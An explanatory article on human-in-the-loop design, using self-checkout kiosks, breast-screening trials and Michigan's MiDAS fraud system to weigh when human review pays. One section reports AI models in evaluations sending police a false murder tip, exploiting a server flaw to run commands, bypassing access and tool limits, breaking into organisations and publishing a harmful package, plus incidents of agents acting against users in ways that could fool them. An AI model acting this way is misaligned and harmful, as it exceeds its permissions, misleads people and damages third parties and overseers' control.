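# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems, with self-checkout kiosks and radiology as examples

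## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop design means arranging an AI system so that a person approves what it does, checks it, or can stop it. A radiologist who reads a scan on which software has circled a suspicious spot is in the loop, and so is the supermarket attendant who walks over when a self-checkout kiosk starts flashing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports more than forty government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

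Having a person in the loop does not guarantee protection. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes setups that depend on many technical design decisions and often fail in ways the person cannot control. "Human in the loop" can also refer to people who label data or give feedback during a model's training, a separate use that Development Gateway includes in its definition.

### Approval, supervision and autonomy

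A person is *in the loop* when a decision cannot take effect until that person has made or approved it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can step in. A system is *autonomous* when its decision takes effect without anyone reviewing that case.

A machine's capability doesn't determine whether a person is in the loop. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself in all conditions but may still have a person in the loop, if the law gives that person a reason to keep hold of the controls.

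Other writers define the term more loosely. For Crootof and colleagues, a human in the loop is anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. This includes many people who are only on the loop by the stricter definition, as well as people who are no use at all. Crootof and colleagues made the definition broad on purpose, because laws keep putting people into automated processes without making sure those people can do the job. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* recommend both in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. A law firm's summary, Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the guidelines' definition of the first as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system." This is weaker than requiring a person's approval, because someone who could have objected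 but wasn't paying attention still satisfies it.

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of elevators, which lost their human in the loop when the operators left if the task is moving the car up and down, but still have every passenger in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

A single machine can switch between arrangements from one minute to the next. When a customer pays for bread and milk and no alert fires, the kiosk handles the sale autonomously, with an attendant on the loop nearby. If the same customer scans a bottle of wine, the attendant is in the loop for that item, because the sale typically can't continue until the attendant has checked the customer's age.

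### Advising and monitoring

These definitions describe two different jobs. In the first, the AI makes suggestions and the person decides. In the second, the AI acts while the person monitors it and can stop it. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person leaves. A scan sits unread until the radiologist comes back, whereas a self-checkout kiosk keeps selling groceries while its attendant is away.

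The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats the two jobs differently. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has one set of controls for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, such as training users and showing them how confident the system is. It adds a second set for operators who supervise a system and have the authority to suspend it or disregard its decisions. The additions include measuring how fast operators react and capping their workload on each shift, which are sensible controls for someone who has to intervene while the system is running.

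The line between the jobs is less firm than it looks on an organisation chart. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that by the time advice reaches the screen, the software has already determined which data count and what to infer from them. If the person then accepts the advice mainly because a machine produced it (a habit known as automation bias), the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were operating autonomously.

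### Levels of automation

Engineers were working on this well before modern AI. In the 1970s a laboratory at MIT studied teleoperators, undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Controlling every movement by hand was clumsy, so the engineers turned to *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while the operator watches and occasionally gives new instructions or takes over. In one sample program, an arm unscrewed a nut by gripping it, turning it half a circle, pulling, and measuring the force. If the force was strong, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take back control at any point by pulling the control stick.

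Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this kind of work and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. In the form that later writers usually give, it runs:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
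6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts and takes no account of the person.

The step from level five to level six matters most for a designer. At level five the system acts only if the person approves, whereas at level six it acts unless the person objects, so someone who is busy, bored or out of the room approves the action by default. Levels two to five keep a person in the loop. Levels six and seven put the person on the loop, and from level eight upwards the person gets less and less information.

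A single number is too crude to describe how automated a system is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan is highly automated in its analysis, but it only recommends a decision and has no part in treating the patient. A self-checkout kiosk gathers and analyses information and halts the sale by itself, but it leaves a person to work out what happened. A designer can therefore raise the level of automation for one function without changing the others.

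Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the most awkward case in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well.

### One scan, from image to report

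A technologist takes the image and checks that it is good enough to read. AI software then analyses it and adds a score for how suspicious the image looks, marks on particular areas, or both. Any such mark or alert is a *flag*. The radiologist looks at the image and the flags, compares them with the patient's history and earlier scans, and makes a judgment. The radiologist may reject or change what the software proposed, which is called an *override*. The radiologist then writes and signs a report, and the patient's doctors act on it.

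Radiology uses human-in-the-loop design in the strict sense, since no diagnosis leaves the department without a radiologist's signature. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the "physician-in-the-loop" model and holds that the radiologist must keep final authority to confirm or override the software.

The radiologist's signature often doesn't cover the order in which scans are read. Many hospitals let software move scans with signs of an emergency up the queue, and nobody approves each change. Moving one patient up delays others, and the radiologist has no say in that decision despite being in the loop for every diagnosis. In one hospital deployment that the review describes, reordering cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for patients with a blood clot in the lungs. A simulation with chest X-rays also found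 much shorter average waits for critical findings, but the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards.

### One basket, from barcode to bag

At a kiosk, the customer scans an item, the kiosk looks up the price, and the customer puts the item in the bagging area. Sensors or cameras compare what the customer scanned with what went into the bag. If the two don't match, the kiosk raises an alert through a message on the screen, a coloured light on a pole, or perhaps a notice on the attendant's handheld device, and it often freezes the sale. The attendant comes over to check and either clears the alert or asks the customer to scan something again. The store is mostly looking for *missed scans*, items that customers bag without scanning, by mistake or on purpose.

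Much of this machinery involves no AI. The weight check is a simple rule. A scale under the bagging area weighs each item, and the kiosk stops the sale if the result differs from the product's expected weight by more than a set amount. The age check on alcohol is also a rule, triggered by the product code. The cameras use AI. A model trained on many example images or videos estimates whether an item went into the bag without being scanned, or whether the item under the scanner matches the product on the label, since a shopper might ring up a steak as bananas. Some kiosks use the same kind of model to recognise loose fruit and vegetables.

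When a weight rule misfires, there is usually a plain reason, such as a child leaning on the scale or an out-of-date weight in the database. A camera model produces a probability, and the attendant may find no reason for it. But the attendant sees the same blinking light in both cases, and somebody has to deal with it. The EDPS likewise applies its advice on oversight to automated decisions whether AI or fixed rules produce them.

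### Measuring right and wrong flags

The radiologist and the attendant are both *reviewers*, people who check an AI system's output, and much of their day depends on the flags it raises. Three measures describe how good the flags are. Suppose software examines 1,000 screening scans, and 10 of the patients have cancer. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
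|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Software does not flag it | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct, here 9 of 108, or about 8%.

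A system that flags 90% of patients with cancer and clears 90% of those without it can still be wrong in eleven of every twelve flags when the disease is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. At a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same software flags 90 sick people and 90 healthy ones, so half its flags are right. Kiosks have the same problem as screening for a rare disease, because most customers scan most things properly.

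Designers can demand better flags, but only up to a point. The software flags a scan when its score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more cancers but usually flags more healthy people too, a link that Crootof and colleagues stress. Real progress means finding more cancers while flagging fewer healthy people, and the gains tend to be modest. In one study described in the radiology review, 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI assistance, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. These figures measure how well the radiologists performed with the software. Patients should care about this combined performance, and the software's own score is only one part of it.

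The table also shows why the choice of arrangement matters. In either arrangement, a person looks at the 99 scans flagged by mistake. A radiologist who reads every scan might also find the one cancer the system missed, but a reviewer who looks only at flagged scans will never see it.

### What the reviewer is there to supply

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons to have a reviewer, and several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving someone's job. For scans and kiosks, the hope is that the reviewer will correct errors, know the context, and be accountable for the result.

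Error correction is the most obvious of these, but human reviewers can miss many errors, as they did in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, accused those who didn't reply of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to review alone. Because having a reviewer doesn't guarantee that most errors are corrected, a designer needs to know the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects.

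Context is whatever the reviewer knows and the system doesn't. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, software that estimates the risk of an operation reasonably assumes that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. At a self-checkout kiosk, the attendant can see that the unexpected extra weight is the customer's handbag. Context is probably the strongest reason to keep a person in the loop, since more accurate software won't help if it never receives the relevant fact. But if reviewers adjust every case to its circumstances, the system no longer treats like cases alike, and that consistency may have been a reason for buying it.

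The last hope is that somebody will answer for the outcome. A radiologist's signature serves this purpose fairly well, because the radiologist is a trained professional who has looked at the image and could have written something else. It works much less well for an attendant who clears an alert in a few seconds while a queue builds up. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the word "scapegoating". Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, and the on-screen notice showing this was too small for either helmsman to register. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then paid to install a modified version of the same navigation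 system on more of its destroyers.

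## Deciding whether an AI system may act without review

Reviewers cost money, slow the work and miss errors, so a designer has to decide whether a system needs one. In Michigan, a state agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud without anyone checking the accusations. In Philadelphia, an AI model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and the company running the model took ten weeks to notice.

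### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, applied rules written by people rather than machine learning, and its designers meant it to run without human oversight, as Bridge Michigan reports.

The fullest figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Officials rechecked 62,784 cases, dating from October 2013 to August 2015, in which the state had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

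| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, which then referred the case to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The older figure of 93% comes from a partial check of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered at the time.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended any fraud. MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment in these cases but wrongly attributed it to fraud, which is a serious mistake when the reason for an overpayment determines whether someone pays a penalty.

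The figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap between the two groups was due to investigators, because they cover only cases that ended in a penalty and omit any false accusations that investigators threw out. If both groups started with the same share of false accusations and investigators never dropped a true one, they would have had to throw out 86% of the false accusations, or more than 60,000 cases, to lower the share from 85% to 44%. The state's announcement gives no count of cases thrown out. If investigators threw out hardly any, the referred cases must have included a smaller share of false accusations from the start, and the human check added little. Either way, investigators left in place about 9,900 findings that the state later reversed.

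Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a newer kind of failure. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's Claude models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

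According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude was prohibited from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The prohibitions didn't mention ordinary forms. Claude filled in a Philadelphia police tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

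The tip did little damage because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police department, which hadn't noticed the tip either, called the delay "unacceptable".

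Anthropic's report covers three other kinds of action:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own web tool

In one case Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, couldn't reach a university's scientific tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's code, and found a flaw that let it run commands. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company thinks the police tip had a different cause, and that Claude was probably producing example content without intending to mislead anyone.

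Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, but it could assess only the cases it had found by then. The company has since built tools that blocked all the described actions in tests, although blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones.

### How errors spread without review

Software that misapplies a rule makes the same mistake in every case that fits the pattern, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rule gets some cases wrong until a colleague notices. In Michigan, employers reported wages by the quarter, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread each total evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment, so an honest claim would look like fraud. The agency found that this kind of averaging accounted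 for 72% of the reversals in one batch of 14,454 cases. Staff had been involved in all of those cases, but a reviewer who works from the same averaged figure as the computer will probably make the same mistake.

Machine-learning models can also become less accurate without becoming less confident when their inputs stop resembling their training data. A kiosk camera may misjudge a cereal box after the manufacturer redesigns it, and scan-reading software may do worse on images from an unfamiliar machine. Something similar may have happened to Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the model published a harmful software package on the real internet after concluding that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was 2026. A model trained mostly on earlier text might well treat that date as implausible. But the testers had also told the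 model that the environment was simulated, so the date doesn't fully explain the mistake.

Although MiDAS had no training data, it still received unfamiliar inputs. The state also ran it on claims from six earlier years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Government Technology quotes a 2014 report that found these old cases harder to process, partly because the data came from a previous system.

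Sometimes the data are accurate but don't include the deciding fact. Payment records can show that someone received too much money, but not whether the person meant to cheat. Hearings often bring out facts that the agency never had. In the year to September 2016, judges changed or reversed the agency's decision in 41% of cases. People tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so judges would probably have changed a smaller share of all decisions. An investigator who sees only the computer's file will be missing the same facts. If review is meant to add context, the reviewer needs some way to get it, such as phoning the claimant.

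Errors can also accumulate when nobody checks for them. Human reviewers leave a record of the mistakes they find, and without one, a system's managers can mistake a lack of reported errors for accuracy. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations that Claude models broke into during the cybersecurity tests had noticed before Anthropic told them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of model activity, missed a break-in from January 2026. The break-in was in a set of records that the search had left out, even though models had internet access there too, and Anthropic found it only in August.

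Managers may also have little reason to look for mistakes that bring in money. While MiDAS was producing fraud penalties, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan, though some of those penalties were presumably deserved.

Some harm remains after an error is discovered. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time. Taking it down didn't undo those installations. Michigan promised to refund more than $20.8 million, but Bridge Michigan describes a woman who was still losing nearly $300 of her benefits every two weeks towards a debt she disputed, even though the state had cleared her of fraud.

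The last protection is an appeal, a review that the affected person has to start. In Michigan this protection often failed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency didn't notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Those who did appeal joined a queue of unemployment cases that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, so the agency could have learned a lot from them much earlier.

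### A test for when review pays

A designer can compare what a review saves with what it costs. Review pays when:

**error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of one review**

Suppose a system gets 5 of every 100 cases wrong, a reviewer catches 3 of those 5, and each error does $50 of harm. Reviewing 100 cases then prevents $150 of harm, so review is worth it if it costs less than $1.50 per case.

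The table applies the test to kiosks and mammograms, using invented figures. In these examples, without review, the kiosk would let every basket through, and the mammogram software would call back every woman it flags and nobody else.

| Case to review | Error rate | Catch rate | Harm per error | Saving per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any basket | 2% | 70% | $8 | $0.11 | $0.60 |
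| Basket with a flag | 30% | 70% | $8 | $1.68 | $0.60 |
| Mammogram without a flag | 0.11% | 30% | $50,000 | $17 | $12 |
| Mammogram with a flag | 92% | 80% | $500 | $367 | $12 |

In the kiosk example, the error is a missed scan, which costs the store $8. An attendant earning $18 an hour takes two minutes to check a basket, so each check costs $0.60. Checking every basket loses money, but checking flagged baskets saves money if more than 7.5% of the flags are right. A store that wants more from its attendants might therefore do better to improve the flags than to order more checks.

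The mammogram figures use the earlier example of 1,000 women, in which the software flags 99 healthy women and misses one cancer among the 892 scans it doesn't flag. Having a radiologist read the flagged scans is an easy choice because it spares many healthy women a needless recall (a return visit for more tests). The choice is much closer for the unflagged scans. The catch rate for these is only 30%, assuming that a cancer the software misses will often be hard for a radiologist to see too. At that rate, reading them is worth the expense only if a missed cancer does more than about $36,000 of harm. People will disagree about what price to put on a missed cancer, and the decision about these scans depends on that price.

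Even on a cautious estimate, human review would have been worthwhile for MiDAS. The Small Business Association of Michigan reports that the state reversed 43,928 findings, and the state's refunds work out at about $470 for each. With an error rate of 85%, an investigator who caught only half the errors would have saved about $200 per case, enough to pay for four hours of work at $50 an hour. The estimate leaves out the distress of the people accused, the hearings and the lawsuits.

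The catch rate is usually the hardest figure to get, and designers shouldn't assume that it stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an AI system clearly acted against a user's intentions, and in 5 of them the system took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

The formula also undervalues the first few reviews because it treats every error as separate. When the same error affects thousands of cases, finding it once can be enough to fix them all. At MiDAS's 85% error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one in ten random cases. Designers who can't have every case reviewed can usually still have a sample reviewed.

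### Rare, severe and irreversible harm

Suppose a system makes an error that does $10 million of harm once in 100,000 cases, and a reviewer would catch half of these errors. Each review then saves $50 on average, which is more than many reviews cost. But a trial of 1,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no such error, so a manager looking at the trial would probably see no benefit from review.

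A statistical rule of thumb is that if a trial of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*. After 1,000 clean cases, that is 0.3%. At that rate, each review in the example would save $15,000 on average. Based on the trial alone, a review could therefore be worth anywhere from nothing to $15,000, so the designer has to rely on other evidence, such as the worst the system could do.

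Whether someone can reverse the error matters just as much. If a kiosk charges a customer twice, the store can refund the money, and the harm is mostly the nuisance of sorting it out. The store can therefore let the kiosk act without review and rely on complaints and spot checks to catch errors. Nobody can unsend a message to the police or undo an operation, so a person has to review actions like these before the system takes them. The same system may take both kinds of action. Claude could have read the Philadelphia page without review and still needed permission to submit the form.

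Because it uses averages, the formula also gives the same weight to a thousand $10 errors as to one $10,000 error, but someone who loses $10,000 may lose their home. Designers also tend to count the harm to the organisation, which in Michigan would have made false accusations look profitable. For some harms, it is more sensible to always require a person to approve the action, whatever the average is.

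### When review does more harm than good

Requiring a person to check everything is impractical when there are hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic eventually widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million records. At one minute per record, a person working without sleep would need more than 900 years to review them. The company used an automated scan to narrow the set to 9.2 million, then had Claude read those.

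In medicine, delay can harm patients. Some hospitals let software move urgent scans up the queue so that a radiologist sees them sooner. This gains nothing if a radiologist must approve each move, because the radiologist would have to look at the scan first. Where specialists are scarce, patients who don't get an unreviewed result may wait months for a reviewed one, which is part of the case for the autonomous medical systems already in use.

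A reviewer can also make an accurate system worse by overriding it when it is right. Suppose a radiologist reads the 892 mammograms without a flag, finds the missed cancer 30% of the time, and recalls 2% of the healthy women. For each extra cancer found, about 59 healthy women come back for tests they didn't need. At $500 for each needless recall, the net saving falls from $17 per scan to about $7, and review no longer covers its $12 cost. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override, so a review step that was worth having when the system was new may not be worth keeping a few years later.

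A designer who can't provide review, or doesn't trust it, can still limit what the system is able to do. After the false tip, for example, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline or stopped running them.

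## Choosing which scans a radiologist reads

Breast screening is a good test of how much reading radiologists can safely give up, because many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists each read every mammogram. A further discussion settles the doubtful cases before the programme recalls anyone. Most of this effort goes on healthy women; in Germany, about 6 of every 1,000 women screened turn out to have breast cancer.

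In *triage*, a programme uses an AI risk score to decide which scans people read and how closely. Using the score only to reorder the queue doesn't reduce the amount of reading and may not help patients much. In a randomised trial of more than 93,000 chest X-rays in England, moving suspicious ones up the queue didn't lead to earlier CT scans or lung cancer diagnoses, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*.

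### From two readers to none

A programme that screens 10,000 women could divide the reading between people and AI in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who reads the scans | Human readings | Scans nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI aids every reading | Two radiologists, both with AI help | 20,000 | 0 |
| AI replaces one reader | One radiologist and the AI | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI sets the number of readers | Two radiologists for the riskiest 10%, one for the rest | 11,000 | 0 |
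| AI clears low-risk scans | Nobody for the lowest 60%, two radiologists for the rest | 8,000 | 6,000 |

In the table, replacing a reader appears to take less work than triage, but the table omits the discussions that follow a disagreement, which can be frequent when one reader is a machine. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* applied both arrangements to 306,839 past mammograms and estimated similar workload savings, 42.5% with AI as a supporting second reader and 39.6% with triage. Both arrangements detected about 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 women.

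Clearing low-risk scans saves only 3,000 more readings than triage, but it is a much bigger change because the system now decides alone for 6,000 women. If one of them has cancer, no radiologist will look at her scan.

### AI as a helper or a second reader

Korea's screening programme uses one radiologist per scan, so AI help there adds a check without removing one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that in the AI-STREAM study radiologists with AI help found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.01 without it, and recalled about as many women. This result supports using AI as an aid but doesn't show whether a programme could drop a reader.

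A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing the second radiologist with AI on about 58,000 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.09, so it is unlikely that the programme would have found fewer cancers with AI as the second reader.

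The workload falls by less than half, though, because using AI as the second reader leads to more arbitration, a further human decision after a disagreement. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, an analysis of 275,900 mammograms, the share of scans that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. For 10,000 women, that means 1,230 arbitrations instead of 330. If an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, the total work falls from 20,330 readings to 11,230, a reduction of 45%. If it takes four times as long, the total falls from 21,320 to 14,920, a reduction of 30%.

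### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software also helped them detect suspicious areas. About 90% of these scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI group required 44% fewer readings, much as in the 10,000-woman example, and 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

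Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan judged normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

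The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly met this standard. The confidence interval also includes no change, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. For every 10,000 women, the plausible results range from about six fewer interval cancers to about three more.

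Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. The value of the improvement therefore depends on how many of the extra cancers were dangerous.

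Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 versus 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most scans if the first reader has AI help. It can't separate the effect of triage from that of the help, because the AI group got both. It also didn't test leaving scans unread. At least one radiologist looked at every scan, and could still notice a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk.

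### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM kept two radiologists for every scan but collected data on what might happen without them. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software came from Vara, a company whose staff were among the paper's authors. It tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted another look.

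Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls hardly changed. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses. Longer follow-up is needed to know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

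These estimates depend on a statistical correction because the scans were not assigned at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and some used it for scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left a larger share of the cancers in the group without AI. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues compared scans with the same AI tag and gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers. They also tested the method on a sham intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. This result is encouraging, but the confidence interval reached 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

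More than half of the extra cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond a milk duct and may never do so. The detection rate for these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. For invasive cancers, the estimated rise was from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is because radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 across the whole group.

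The 20 cancers include only those that radiologists found, and the tag may have affected how carefully they looked. In the control group, where radiologists couldn't see the tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group they found 1.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain much of the difference, but automation bias would also produce a gap like this.

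Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. Tagged scans made up 59% of the AI group, so skipping them would have saved about 46% of the reading time. This estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study, but their work would change because cancers would be more than twice as common among those scans.

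### Scans nobody reads: the Spanish trial

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and tested letting software clear some scans by itself. The trial was *paired*, meaning that the researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women and compared the results. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI help.

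The fullest figures are in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. It also recalled about 220 more women, a rise of 14.8%, which failed the trial's own standard of at most 5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and the radiologist Manisha Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, report that recall met the standard, which these figures contradict. The Córdoba programme's recall rules may have contributed to the rise. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study there, the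 programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, with no arbitration.

Leaving scans unread can't have improved detection, because a scan that nobody reads never leads to a recall. All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were therefore in scans that radiologists read with AI help. The standard strategy found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Of these, 11 were in scans that the software had cleared, and 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with AI help and passed as normal.

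Leaving some scans unread therefore missed at least 11 cancers and saved radiologists 39,834 readings. A programme that gave radiologists AI help and still had them read every scan might have found those 11 as well. The trial didn't include that arrangement, which is the comparison a designer would most want.

The rate of missed cancers also varied with the type of scan. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in *tomosynthesis* scans, which combine X-ray images from several angles into a layered picture. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,000 tomosynthesis scans cleared, compared with one for every 5,400 ordinary mammograms. Allegretto reports that detection and recall barely changed with tomosynthesis, so the AI strategy saved work there without finding noticeably more cancers. Eleven cases are too few to be sure of the difference, but they are a reason to test a threshold separately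 for each type of scan.

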